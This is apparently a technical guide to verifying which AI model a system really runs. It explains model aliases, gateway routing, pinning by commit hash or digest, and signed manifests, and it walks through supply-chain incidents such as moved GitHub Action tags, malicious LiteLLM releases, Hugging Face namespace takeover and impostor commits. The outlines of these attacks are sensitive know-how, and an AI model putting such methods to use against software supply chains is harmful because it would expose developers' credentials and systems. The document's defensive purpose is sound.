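# Checking which AI model actually runs: movable names, pinned versions and signed manifests

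## From a model's name to the model that runs

An AI model is stored as a set of files. The largest files hold the weights, the numbers that training produced. Smaller ones hold the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes, and settings for the software that runs the model. Programs usually request a model by name, and other software turns the name into particular files on a particular machine. The model route is the whole path from the name to the model that produces the answer.

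Much of the software between a model's name and the model that runs usually belongs to other people. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, measured a typical stack of 48 open-source projects, from data collection to serving, and found that it depends on 11,508 further software packages. Engineers faced the same problem earlier with ordinary software, and they developed most of the remedies now used for models (hashes, signatures and fixed versions) there.

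### A document assistant with two routes

A company might have a document assistant that answers staff questions by finding passages in the company's files and having a model write the answer. Questions about confidential contracts might go to an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. The company downloads this model from Hugging Face, the main public hub for such models, and runs it on its own cluster with vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models.

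The company sends all other questions over the internet to a hosted model, one of Anthropic's Claude models, and never holds the model's files. These requests pass through a gateway, a service that forwards model requests to one of several providers or models. The company's platform team runs the gateway with LiteLLM, an open-source program.

The assistant's own configuration contains two names, `contracts-model` and `general-model`. Both are references. A reference is any text that selects a model, a file or a piece of code, such as a name, an address or a hash. Resolution turns a reference into a particular set of files or a particular served model, and each of the two names goes through more than one resolution step.

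### The downloaded model

The assistant sends its request for `contracts-model` to the cluster. The cluster's operators started the server there with `--model` set to a repository on the hub, say `example-lab/reader-8b`, and `--served-model-name` set to `contracts-model`, the name the server accepts in requests. According to vLLM's documentation, the server also copies that name into the `model` field of every response. The field therefore shows a label the operators chose, and it would be the same if the server ran different weights.

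Next the server needs files. A hub repository keeps its version history in Git, the version-control system most programmers use, and each saved version is a commit. A tag, such as `v1.0`, is a label that someone attaches to one commit. A branch, such as `main`, is a label that moves forward with every new commit. People with the right access can usually move tags too, so both count as mutable tags, meaning labels that someone can later point at different content. The operators can pick a version with a third setting, `--revision`, which accepts a branch, a tag or a commit identifier. If they leave it out, they get the default version. Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* explains that the hub's own download functions default to the latest version of `main`.

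Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* describes how this resolution works on disk. A folder named `refs` holds a small text file for each branch or tag. In the example, `refs/main` contains only a 40-character commit hash beginning `bbc77c81`. The software reads the hash, opens the folder named after it, and finds links to the model's files. Whenever a program downloads by branch or tag, the software writes the latest commit hash into the text file. Two servers in one cluster, started a week apart with separate caches, can therefore run different weights under the same name.

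vLLM also has separate revision settings for the tokenizer and for any model code that comes from the hub, and it uses the default version of each if the operator leaves its setting empty. An operator who has pinned the weights may therefore still be running a tokenizer from a different date. By default, vLLM loads weights in the newer safetensors format, and it uses the older PyTorch format if the repository has no safetensors files.

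### The hosted model

The request for `general-model` goes to the gateway. LiteLLM's *YAML configuration* separates the name the gateway receives from the name it passes on, and the platform team has mapped `general-model` to `anthropic/claude-sonnet-4-5`. That makes `general-model` an alias, a name that a provider, tool or gateway maps to a specific model and may remap. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also accepts an alias, `sonnet`, which Anthropic resolves to the latest version unless the customer fixes one.

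Several settings in a gateway's configuration can together determine which model a name reaches. LiteLLM spreads requests over all entries that share a name. A separate setting redirects one name to another. In LiteLLM's sample file, it sends every request for `gpt-5.6` to `gpt-6-luna`. The same file contains fallback rules, which send a request to another model when the requested one fails. Customers of OpenRouter, a commercial gateway, can also list fallback models, and by default any error can trigger them, including a rate limit or a moderation flag, according to OpenRouter's *Models & Routing*.

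LiteLLM can also store model entries in a database. If the platform team turns this on, an administrator can add a second `general-model` through a web page. LiteLLM then sends the new entry a share of the requests that had gone to the one in the file. The file doesn't change, so someone who reads only the file would not notice.

Anthropic receives the name `claude-sonnet-4-5` and resolves it again. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* describes this short form as an alias for the most recent dated snapshot, for example `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`. A snapshot is a version of a hosted model that the provider promises not to change. Anthropic's *Get a Model* documents a call that a program can use to look up which snapshot an alias currently points to.

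A name's form is a poor guide to whether it can move. `claude-sonnet-4-6` has the same form as the alias above, but it is a snapshot. It has no date because Anthropic stopped putting dates in its model names with that generation. On OpenRouter, `~anthropic/claude-opus-latest` is a movable name that selects the newest Claude Opus.

Anthropic keeps the weights behind a snapshot's name fixed but may update the software around them, such as the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which picks each next piece of text from the model's probabilities. When a long-stable model starts to behave differently, Anthropic considers such an update the most likely cause.

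### How a name becomes a trust boundary

A trust boundary is a point in a system where control passes from one party to another, and the receiving party must either check what crosses it or trust it. Some trust boundaries are easy to see, such as a firewall or a contract with a cloud provider. A movable name creates one that nobody planned. An engineer who leaves a model's version set to `main` accepts in advance whatever the repository's owners, or an intruder with the owners' password, publish next. Code review at the engineer's company won't catch the new version, because none of the company's own files change.

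For the document assistant, quite a few people are in a position to do this:

| Reference | What it resolves to | Who can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| `contracts-model` | A server on the cluster and the repository it loads | The cluster's operators |
| `main` | One commit of the repository | The model's publisher, anyone with the publisher's credentials, the hub |
| `general-model` | One or more models behind the gateway | The platform team and the gateway's administrators |
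| `claude-sonnet-4-5` | A dated snapshot | Anthropic |
| `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` | Fixed weights inside Anthropic's current serving software | Anthropic, which promises to leave the weights alone |

The table leaves out the makers of the software, who could change any of these results with an update. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a harmful update from early 2026, when attackers published a release of LiteLLM that stole credentials.

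Most moves of a name are welcome, because customers get a publisher's bug fix or a provider's better model without any work. OpenRouter's *latest resolution* offers moving aliases for this purpose, and OpenRouter tries to keep requests working when an alias moves. If a request turns off reasoning (the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer) and the alias moves to a model that cannot run without it, OpenRouter turns reasoning on at the lowest level that the model supports. The same request to a fixed model name returns an error. The automatic switch suits a team that wants continuity, but it removes an error that would have warned a team that needs to know which model runs.

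### Why a digest cannot move

A digest is the output of a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256. SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same bytes always give the same digest, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Some files must share a digest, since there are more possible files than digests, but finding such a pair by brute force would take about 2^128 attempts, so in practice a digest identifies exact bytes.

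Fisa (2026), in *Caleta*, gives a small working example. Caleta is an open-source program that checks a model file before it starts a local server. Fisa tested it on a compressed version of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. The file has 491,400,032 bytes and its SHA-256 digest begins `74a4da8c`. If *a* is the file, *b* the expected length and *h* the expected digest, the server starts only when

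|*a*| = *b* and SHA-256(*a*) = *h*.

A tag has no such connection to content. The name `main` stays the same whatever the repository holds. Git deliberately keeps names and content apart, and UT Austin's *Git internals* describes them as separate objects. Somebody can move a tag by replacing one line of text, but to make a digest refer to a different file, they would have to find one that produces the same digest. Engineers therefore pin what they depend on, which means selecting it by a reference that nobody can move, such as a digest or a full commit hash. A file's digest covers only that file, whereas a commit hash covers a whole version of the repository and changes when any file in it does. In Hugging Face's example, two commits have different README files but share one 321 MB file of weights.

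A model consists of several files, so a check needs a digest for each. A manifest lists each of a model's files with its path and digest. The manifest for `contracts-model` might have three lines, for `model.safetensors`, `tokenizer.json` and `config.json`.

A digital signature ties such a list to its signer. The signer produces the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. Signing tools hash the content to a short digest and sign that instead of gigabytes of weights, as *Sentry* (2025) describes for Sigstore, a widely used signing system. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes one signature over the entire manifest, so altering any listed file makes verification fail. In the example, the lab behind `reader-8b` signs its manifest and the company verifies it with the lab's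 public key. That key serves as the signer identity, which is the key, certificate or login identity that the company has decided to accept for this model.

A provenance record is a statement of where something came from and how it was made, ideally signed by the maker. If a colleague compressed `reader-8b` to fit on smaller machines, the record would contain the digest of the original weights, the name and version of the conversion program, and the settings used.

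### Four questions behind the word "verified"

People call a model verified when they have answered any one of four questions:

- Are these the same bytes?
- Who vouches for them?
- How did they come about?
- Are they what is running now?

Comparing a file's digest with an expected digest shows whether the file has the expected bytes, but the check is only as reliable as the source of the expected digest. Fisa builds Caleta around the distinction between integrity, which this comparison checks, and "authenticated provenance", which requires establishing through a trusted channel who supplied the file or the manifest. Suppose the company copies the expected digest for `reader-8b` from the web page that offers the file. An intruder who controls the page can replace both, and the comparison will still succeed. The tested version of Caleta cannot rule this out because it has no signed manifests,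 so it labels its verification reports `integrity_only`.

A signature closes that gap, provided the company already knows whose signature to expect. Otherwise, the intruder can generate a key and sign the replaced files with it, and the signature will be valid. Even the right signature shows only who signed the files, and the lab may have signed a model with a serious flaw.

It is harder to check how a model was produced than how an ordinary program was. Given the source code and a careful build procedure, an outsider can rebuild a program and compare digests. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that this fails for training because the order in which graphics chips schedule their work varies, as does the rounding in long sums. These small differences grow over millions of steps, so two runs of the same procedure end with different weights. An intruder in the training cluster could therefore produce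 a model with hidden harmful behavior and a valid provenance record, and no outsider could expose it by repeating the training. Readers of the record have to trust whoever signed it. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest limiting this trust to the training itself, since steps such as format conversion can give identical output from identical input, which lets anyone recheck them.

None of the other answers establishes what is running now. Somebody can replace a file after the check but before the server loads it, a gap that Fisa lists as open in Caleta. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) argues that the check has to happen on the data path, where the bytes travel to the server, because it can tie them to a digest only there. The wrong software may also load the right bytes. Dhekne's *Modelstamp* (2026) addresses model files that stay identical while the programs that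 load them change, and stores the versions of selected packages with the file's digest for later comparison. On a cluster like the company's, a routing rule can also send requests to another model without changing any model file.

When the model is hosted, the company has no file to hash. As Cesarano and Monperrus point out, only the provider controls versions, and customers can seldom keep a copy of the weights. Anthropic vouches for its models through its promise about snapshots. Beyond such a promise, the company needs indirect evidence: the model name in each response, tests of the answers themselves, or, where a provider offers one, a signed report from the hardware about the software it loaded.

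## Find every name that someone else can redirect

The company can check only the names it knows about, so it first lists every reference on its two model routes. The names in the assistant's own configuration are easy to find, but most of the others are in less obvious places, such as the commands that start the servers, the gateway's database, and the jobs that build the software.

### How to make the inventory

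An engineer can follow one request at a time. They start with a name in the assistant's configuration, find the setting that resolves it, and write down the result. Each further name in the result gets its own row. The search ends at content that a digest identifies, or at a provider such as Anthropic, whose systems the company cannot inspect. The engineer then does the same for the software that handles the request, including its container images. A container image packages a program with everything it needs to run, and people usually select one by tag.

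Some names appear outside configuration files. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found Hugging Face model names in default arguments, documentation and example notebooks. They advise searching code comments too, since people copy working commands from them.

For each reference, the engineer records who can move it, when it is resolved, what it can change, and what would reveal a change. The owner, the platform that stores the name, and anyone with the owner's credentials can move it. The automated accounts that publish releases often can as well.

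How soon a bad change arrives depends on when the reference resolves. Some references resolve once, when an engineer builds an image. Others resolve at every server start, build or request, so an automatic restart can load new content while nobody is watching.

Redirecting a reference can also affect more than the model's answers. A build tool can read the passwords of the job it runs in, which puts everything that job publishes at risk. The best entry for the last column is a value that someone can look up and compare, such as a commit hash. If there is no such value, the row should record that.

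### The document assistant's inventory

The table below adds some details to the example. The company has added an adapter that a consultancy trained on contract language. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model's behavior. The company runs vLLM and LiteLLM from public container images, and its build jobs scan those images with Trivy, a security tool.

| Reference | Who can move it | When it is resolved | What it can change | What would reveal a change |
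|---|---|---|---|---|
| `contracts-model` | The cluster's operators | At server start | All answers about contracts | The start command (the `model` field in responses would not) |
| `example-lab/reader-8b` | The lab, the hub, and anyone who registers the name after the lab gives it up | At download | All the model's files | A missing page, or a redirect to another owner |
| `main` in that repository | The lab and anyone with its credentials | At download | All the model's files | The commit hash in `refs/main` |
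| Tokenizer and model code (settings left empty) | The owners of the repositories they come from | At server start | How the model reads text, and what code runs on the cluster | Their own commit hashes |
| `example-consulting/contracts-adapter` | The consultancy | When the server loads the adapter | Answers about contracts | The adapter's commit hash |
| `vllm/vllm-openai:latest` | vLLM's maintainers and their release system | When a machine pulls the image | How the weights load and run | The image's digest |
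| `general-model` | The platform team and gateway administrators | At every request | Which provider and model answer | The configuration file and the database, read together |
| `litellm:main-stable` | LiteLLM's maintainers and their release system | When a machine pulls the image | Routing, prompts and the provider keys | The image's digest |
| LiteLLM's price list on `main` | Anyone who can merge changes to LiteLLM | When the gateway starts or reloads the list | Cost records and some access rules | Missing costs or unexpected refusals |
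| `claude-sonnet-4-5` | Anthropic | At every request | The model | Anthropic's lookup call |
| Python packages without a version | Each package's maintainers | At installation | Any program that uses the package | A list of installed versions and digests |
| `aquasecurity/trivy-action@0.28.0` | Aqua Security and anyone with its credentials | At every build | The build's passwords and everything it publishes | The commit hash in the build log |

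The price list is easy to miss because no one at the company typed its name. A running gateway fetches this file of model prices and limits from LiteLLM's repository. On January 27, 2026, someone merged a malformed entry into it, and LiteLLM reported that gateways silently fell back to an old local copy for about 20 minutes. The only effect was that some users lost cost tracking for newer models. A month later, a reload of the same list caused gateways to refuse requests for `claude-sonnet-4-6` from users whose access rule allowed every Anthropic model. Neither fault was an attack, but both show that a change on someone else's `main` branch can affect a gateway that nobody has updated.

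The gateway software also rewrites requests on their way to the provider. In July 2026, an update changed where LiteLLM placed system messages in requests that Claude Code sent to Claude through Amazon Bedrock. The change broke prompt caching, which lets a provider charge less for text it has already processed. The answers stayed correct, so customers may notice such a change only from their bills. Those who reported this one were spending two to three times as much per day.

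An inventory also helps a team rule out exposure to an attack. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of `mistralai`, the Python package for calling Mistral's models. LiteLLM could tell its users that they didn't need to do anything, because the gateway calls Mistral's service directly and never loads that package.

### Build tools

A build job usually holds the credentials for publishing what it builds, so whoever controls one of its tools may be able to replace the finished product. GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running such jobs, reads the steps of each job from a text file. Many steps are "actions", small programs that other people keep in their own repositories. The file identifies each action by its repository and tag, and GitHub looks up the tag again each time the job runs.

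More than 23,000 repositories used `tj-actions/changed-files`, an action that lists the files a code change touches. In March 2025, an attacker moved most of its version tags to a single malicious commit. The malicious code wrote the job's passwords and keys into the build log, which anyone can read if the repository is public. Jobs that selected the action by an earlier commit hash kept running the old code. The incident is recorded as CVE-2025-30066.

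A year later, an attacker did the same to Trivy, a scanner made by Aqua Security. According to GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), on March 19, 2026 the attacker moved 76 of the 77 version tags of `trivy-action`, which runs the scanner, and all 7 tags of `setup-trivy`, which installs it. The attacker also released a malicious version of the scanner, 0.69.4. Snyk (2026) had reported 75 of 76 tags for `trivy-action`. Both counts leave one tag untouched, which was 0.35.0 according to GitHub's advisory. Aqua had published that version using GitHub's immutable releases feature, which prevents later changes to a release.

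Aqua had disclosed an earlier break-in on March 1 and had replaced its credentials, but it did not revoke all the old ones at once. The replacement took a few days, and the attacker could have used a credential that still worked to steal the new ones. On March 22, an attacker used separately stolen credentials to publish Trivy images on Docker Hub, a public store for container images, as versions 0.69.5 and 0.69.6. Trivy's GitHub repository had no such versions, so comparing the two places would have exposed the false ones. A project that publishes in two places needs two rows in the inventory because different credentials control each place.

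Pinning an action to a commit hash did not protect everyone. Commits of `trivy-action` from before April 9, 2025 were harmless themselves but fetched `setup-trivy` by tag, so anyone who had pinned one still got the malicious installer if a job ran during those hours. Eclipse Foundation's *Stop trusting mutable references* (2026) reports a finding by BoostSecurity that 32% of the top-starred actions on GitHub's marketplace fetch movable content in this way even when the user has pinned them. The foundation recommends poutine, an open-source scanner that flags such actions, and suggests dropping actions that a few lines of shell script can replace.

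The builds looked normal because the malicious code ran first and then let the real scan finish. A successful build was therefore no evidence that the tag still pointed to the right code. The Eclipse Foundation calls the incident "a trust-resolution problem". StepSecurity's monitoring tool did detect unexpected network connections from the builds on the machines where it was running.

On March 23, the attackers compromised Checkmarx, another security company. Wiz's *KICS GitHub Action Compromised* attributes both attacks to the same group, TeamPCP, with high confidence, partly because the malicious code used the same encryption key. The attackers moved the tags of two Checkmarx actions. Wiz lists 35 moved tags, each with its malicious commit, for the action that runs KICS, a scanner for infrastructure settings. Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, reports 91 for the other action,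 `ast-github-action`. Some later accounts mistakenly give the figure of 91 for the KICS action. Checkmarx (2026) confirmed that attackers had compromised both actions but did not say how many tags they moved.

Hartman's evidence is a GitHub activity log showing 91 tag deletions during Checkmarx's cleanup, and the account of a researcher who was working on the incident at a Checkmarx customer. The log is good evidence of how many tags existed but weaker evidence that the attackers had moved all of them. However, three of the malicious commits were still visible, and Wiz had also thought it likely that all tags were affected. Public reports had at first confirmed only one bad tag, 2.3.28, so a team that searched its logs for that tag alone would have missed jobs that used any of the other 90.

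The attackers also made a separate commit for each of these tags, with a false date and a plausible message. Dates and messages are therefore no help in the last column of the inventory, but a commit hash that someone recorded earlier is useful there.

In May 2026, attackers used the same method on two actions from the actions-cool project, which help maintainers manage issues and comments. Daily Security Review's *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack Hijacks actions-cool Tags* reports that they moved the version tags to an "imposter commit", which an attacker makes in a fork (a personal copy of the repository). A tag in the original repository can point to such a commit even though it isn't in the original's history, so a developer who checked that history for suspicious changes would have found nothing. Jobs that selected the actions by commit hash were unaffected.

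### The gateway

LiteLLM's build jobs used Trivy to scan for security problems. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the developers believe the attackers obtained the credentials for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, through these scans. On March 24, five days after the Trivy tags moved, the attackers uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI without going through LiteLLM's release system or changing its source code.

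The bare name `litellm` began pointing to a new version, but no existing version changed. An installer resolves that name to the newest version unless told otherwise. Some victims hadn't requested LiteLLM themselves, because another package they used, such as a framework for AI agents, installed it for them. The official container image was unaffected because its build file requested fixed versions.

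PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives a rough estimate of how often people install LiteLLM without pinning a version. Users normally install it 15 to 20 million times a week, or about 1,700 times a minute. At that rate, there would have been about 260,000 installations in the two and a half hours when the malicious versions were available. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of those versions and concluded that 40 to 50% of installations were set to use the newest version. The estimate assumes an average installation rate for that morning. It does not give the number of victims, because one automated system can account for many downloads.

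In October 2026, the container images were affected too. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a configuration file that someone at LiteLLM had put in a public repository in May. The file contained the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. The developers soon noticed, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but never canceled the master key. On October 10, an attacker used it to enter that system and found an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization.

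The attacker used the owner's token to collect tokens from two engineers, then tried to change the repository that assembles releases so that it would take the package from a malicious repository. The release repository's approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker switched them off with the owner's token. Normally a release also needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, but the team had relaxed this rule that week to publish fixes faster. On October 21, the attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

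LiteLLM's own release system "built, signed and published" the malicious version 1.107.0, in LiteLLM's words. The signature came from the right signer, so checking it would not have exposed the problem. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, reports that the container tags `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable` all pointed to malicious images. If the company's gateway had pulled `main-stable` during those hours, it would have run a program that stole, among other things, the provider keys in the gateway's database. The word "stable" in a tag describes what its owner intends to put there, but it doesn't prevent the tag from being moved to a different image.

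According to a later timeline from Checkmarx (2026), attackers used credentials left over from March to publish a malicious KICS container image on April 22. Sophos' *Supply chain attacks hit Checkmarx and Bitwarden developer tools* (2026) lists the affected tags, which include not only `latest` but also the exact version `v2.1.20`.

The exposure times in these incidents range from under two hours to about half a day:

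| Reference | Exposure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| `trivy-action` tags | About 12 hours | GitHub |
| `setup-trivy` tags | About 4 hours | GitHub |
| Trivy 0.69.4 | About 3 hours | GitHub |
| KICS action tags | 3 hours 52 minutes | Checkmarx, Wiz |
| `ast-github-action` tags | 3 hours 52 minutes, or up to 6 hours 18 minutes | Checkmarx; Hartman |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 2 hours 32 minutes, or about 40 minutes | PyPI; LiteLLM |
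| LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI | About 1 hour 45 minutes | Wang |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 container images | About 2 hours 40 minutes | Wang |

For `ast-github-action`, the longer figure covers the time until Checkmarx finished deleting the tags. For the March release of LiteLLM, PyPI's figure deserves more weight because PyPI runs the store and took the files down. LiteLLM told users to treat any installation made during a period of more than five hours as suspect. A team searching its logs should use the longest period anyone has reported.

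The inventory records when each reference is resolved because the timing affects the risk. A job that runs once a day at an arbitrary hour had about a 50% chance of running while the `trivy-action` tags were malicious, and about a 10% chance of installing LiteLLM while the March versions were available. A job that runs on every code change would almost certainly have run while the tags were malicious, unless the project was very quiet. A server that pulls a new image once a month had about a 0.4% chance of doing so during the container exposure in October. References that resolve often and can reach passwords should be fixed first. In the example, these are the build tools and the unversioned packages, none of which would appear on a list of the company's models.

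### Names that their owners give up

Someone can also take over a name without stealing credentials. On Hugging Face, a model's full name combines its author's account name with the model's own name, as in `example-lab/reader-8b`. Saraf and Balassiano, of Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that after an author deletes an account, anyone can register its name. They call the resulting attack "model namespace reuse".

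Suppose the lab behind `reader-8b` deletes its account. Requests for the model now fail with a "not found" error, which at least alerts the company to a problem. If a stranger then registers `example-lab` and uploads a model called `reader-8b`, the requests succeed again but deliver the stranger's files. An engineer who sees the error disappear may well think the hub had a temporary fault.

A transfer gives less warning. Suppose another firm buys the lab, moves the model to its own account and then deletes the lab's account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new location, so the company's servers keep working and nobody has a reason to edit the configuration. If a stranger then registers the old account name and uploads a model under the old model name, Hugging Face serves that model instead of redirecting, and the company gets the wrong files without any request failing.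 The only sign beforehand is that the old name redirects to a different account and the original account no longer exists, which someone has to check for.

Saraf and Balassiano demonstrated the attack on two cloud platforms that let customers deploy models from Hugging Face. On Google's Vertex AI, they looked for models that Google still listed as verified for deployment although the author's account no longer existed. They registered one of these account names and uploaded a model with hidden code that connected back to their servers. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to its container, which had limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. They repeated the attack on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry and obtained the deployed endpoint's permissions, which gave them initial access to the customer's Azure environment. They later removed the malicious code from both models.

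The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that refer to models whose author names anyone could register. Kaggle, a Google site for data science, offered several such models in its own catalog. A customer can therefore be exposed without contacting Hugging Face. An inventory row for a model from a cloud catalog should also record where the catalog gets the files.

Google learned of the problem in February 2025 and now scans every day for models whose authors have disappeared. It marks them "verification unsuccessful", which prevents customers from deploying them on Vertex AI but doesn't protect people who deploy models elsewhere. Saraf and Balassiano also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, but when they published in September 2025, they still considered the problem a threat to anyone who selects models by name alone. A full commit hash would protect the company, because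 the stranger's new repository would not contain that commit unless the stranger had uploaded the original files.

### Names that were wrong from the start

In 2026, a fake OpenAI repository appeared on Hugging Face. Unlike the attacks above, a look-alike doesn't require anyone to steal a credential or take over an abandoned account. The name belongs to the impostor from the start and is never redirected, and the victim chooses it by mistake.

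The four facts in the inventory would not expose such a repository. Its owner is the only one who can move it, and its commit hash may stay the same for months. Pinning it would only ensure that every server ran the same malicious files. The company therefore needs to check the owner once, before it adds the row, using a source outside the hub, such as a link from the lab's own website. Recording the source of the name in the same row would let a colleague who later finds `reader-8b` under two similar accounts tell which one the company meant to use.

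## Pin downloaded models, containers and code

With the inventory finished, the company can replace its movable references with pins. The form of a pin depends on the system that stores the content:

| Kind of reference | Movable form | Pinned form | What the pin fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face repository | `--revision main` or `--revision v1.0` | `--revision` with the full 40-character commit hash | Every file in one version of the repository |
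| Container image | `vllm/vllm-openai:latest` | `vllm/vllm-openai@sha256:…` | The complete image |
| Ollama model | `qwen3:8b` | The same tag, plus a recorded manifest digest to compare | Weights, prompt template and settings |
| GitHub Action | `actions/checkout@v7.0.1` | `actions/checkout@3d3c42e5…` (all 40 characters) | The action's own code |
| Python package | `litellm` | An exact version, plus `--hash=sha256:…` | The package file |
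| Program that a script downloads | A web address | The address, plus a `sha256sum -c` check | The downloaded file |

Pinning an action to a commit requires the full hash. GitHub stopped accepting shortened hashes in 2021, according to Houwing's *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* (2026). It is also easy to copy the wrong hash, because an annotated Git tag has its own hash, and GitHub's lookup call returns that instead of the commit's. To avoid this mistake, tenthirtyam's *why you should pin github actions to commit hashes* (2026) gives the command `git ls-remote` with `^{}` after the tag's name, which makes Git follow the tag to its commit.

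One container tag often covers several images, each for a different type of processor, so the digest depends on which image a machine selects. The build tool Dagger handles this with a lockfile, which records what each movable name resolved to so that later runs can reuse the result. The sample entry in Dagger's *Lockfiles* stores the tag `alpine:latest`, the platform `linux/amd64` and the resulting digest together.

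Users of Ollama, a program for running models on a single machine, normally select a model by tag, and pulling the same tag again can download new content. Ollama reports a manifest digest for each installed model. The `ollama list` command shows only the first 12 characters of the digest, but Ollama's API returns the full digest, which a team can record and compare after every pull.

### Commit hashes and weight digests

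The hash of a downloaded weight file will never match the commit hash. Git computes the commit hash with SHA-1, an older hash function than SHA-256, from a short text that contains the author, the date, the message, the hash of the previous commit and the hash of a folder listing. The listing contains a hash for each file.

For a large weight file, the Hugging Face repository holds only a pointer, a text file of three lines. It gives the size and SHA-256 digest of the real file, which the hub stores elsewhere. The commit hash therefore reaches the weights through a chain:

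commit hash → folder listing → pointer → SHA-256 digest → weights

If someone changes the weights, every earlier link changes too. The company should record both the commit hash and the SHA-256 digest for `reader-8b`. It needs the commit hash to request the right version and the digest to recognize the weights after someone has copied them to a disk without Git history.

Since 2017, researchers have been able to construct two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, but only when they control both files. An intruder who wants to replace a commit that an honest developer has already made must match an existing hash, which is much harder. A publisher who prepares two versions in advance is a more realistic danger, but the recorded SHA-256 digest would still expose a swap of the weights.

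### What stays loose in the document assistant

The cluster's operators pin `reader-8b` by adding `--revision` and a full commit hash to the start command. They also need vLLM's `--tokenizer-revision` and `--code-revision`. The latter pins the Python code that some models need and vLLM doesn't include. If the operators set `--trust-remote-code`, the server downloads and runs this code. A model's `config.json can refer to code in a different repository, which the weights' commit hash doesn't cover. The operators can pin that code separately, or read it once and keep a copy beside the weights.

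The contracts adapter has its own repository, so it needs its own pin. Its settings file names the base model, often without a commit, so a tool that finds the base model through the adapter may load newer weights than the ones the consultancy trained the adapter on. The operators can avoid both problems by downloading the adapter at a fixed commit and giving vLLM the path of the local folder.

Container images raise a similar problem when the company builds its own. Suppose it adds a monitoring program to the vLLM image, and its build file begins with `FROM vllm/vllm-openai:latest`. The digest of the finished image fixes what the cluster runs today, but the next build looks up `latest` again and may get a different base image. The *CI Dependency Pinning Policy* in sebastienrousseau/dotfiles, a developer's policy, requires the form `FROM image:tag@sha256:<digest>`. Docker then selects the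 image by its digest, and the tag only helps human readers. Any packages that the build file installs need pins too. With the `--require-hashes` option, Python's installer, pip, refuses to install anything unless every package has a hash, including dependencies.

A gateway running from a pinned image still fetches LiteLLM's price list from a `main` branch. The platform team can set `LITELLM_LOCAL_MODEL_COST_MAP` to `True` so the gateway uses the copy inside the image.

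The operators can check for anything they haven't pinned by downloading all the pinned files and then starting the server on a machine with no internet access. If something still has to be looked up by name, the server usually fails to start and gives an error that identifies it. This test misses downloads that happen only after startup, and programs that silently fall back to an old copy, as LiteLLM did with its price list.

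### Pinned code that fetches unpinned content

Critics of pinning argue that it gives false assurance, and their best evidence comes from build tools. Palo Alto Networks' *Unpinnable Actions* (2023) describes a workflow (the text file that defines a job's steps) that pinned the action `pyupio/safety` to a full commit hash. At that commit, the action was set to run the container image `pyupio/safety-v2-beta:latest`. Anyone who could publish that image could run their own code in the job without changing the action's files.

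Other actions install packages without fixed versions, call further actions by tag, or download a script without checking its digest. Palo Alto Networks scanned the 1,000 actions with the most stars and found that 32% did at least one of these things, a figure the Eclipse Foundation credits to BoostSecurity. The scan covered only settings files and container build files, so it could not detect downloads inside an action's JavaScript code, and the true share may have been higher. Palo Alto Networks also found that 67% of the popular open-source projects it examined that pin their actions had pinned at least one action of this kind.

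Pinning still protects against an attacker who changes the action's own repository, as happened with `tj-actions/changed-files` and Trivy. Palo Alto Networks recommends pinning all actions for that reason. If a team needs an action that fetches movable content, it can copy the action's repository and pin the content there.

Some downloads are hard to pin in advance. In *Help Shape Workflow Dependency Locking*, a discussion that GitHub opened about its plans, the maintainer of a spell-checking action explained that users choose its dictionaries when they run it. No list could contain every possible choice. The maintainer offered to report the address and hash of each file the action had fetched, which would help after an incident but wouldn't prevent one.

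### Commits from outside the project

Vaines (2026), in *The Comforting Lie Of SHA Pinning*, shows that an action pinned by commit hash can run code from outside the named repository. Vaines created a small action and an application that used it by commit hash. Playing the attacker, Vaines then used a second account to fork the action, add a step to the fork and propose a change to the application. The change replaced only the hash and kept the original repository's name. GitHub ran the fork's code under the original name.

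This works because a repository and its forks share stored objects, so GitHub can find a fork's commit when someone asks the original repository for it. Houwing traces this weakness to a 2023 demonstration by the security company Chainguard, which called such a commit an "impostor commit". GitHub acknowledges the problem when discussing its locking plans. GitHub's *secure use* tells people to check that a hash comes from the action's repository and not a fork.

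Vaines concludes that the industry has replaced a weak guarantee with a worse one, since a tag at least belongs to one repository. A reader in rrampage's forum thread about the essay disagreed, arguing that the hash is immutable and pinning works as intended. The experiment supports the reader, since it did not change what the old hash selected, and the attack succeeded only because someone accepted a new hash. An attacker who moves a tag doesn't need anyone at the victim's company to accept anything. Tags don't keep forks out either, as the actions-cool attackers showed by pointing version tags at an imposter commit. The essay also wrongly describes the Trivy incident as typosquatting, the use of look-alike names, when the attackers moved real tags.

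Vaines is more convincing about code review. Reviewers see a familiar repository name, an unreadable 40-character hash and perhaps a comment such as `# v4.1.1`, which anyone can write next to any hash. Few people will look up the commit every time. Software can check more reliably. Classmethod's *Securely Pinning Action Versions in GitHub Actions* (2026) recommends zizmor, an open-source checker, to find commits that belong to a fork.

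### GitHub's pinning policy and immutable releases

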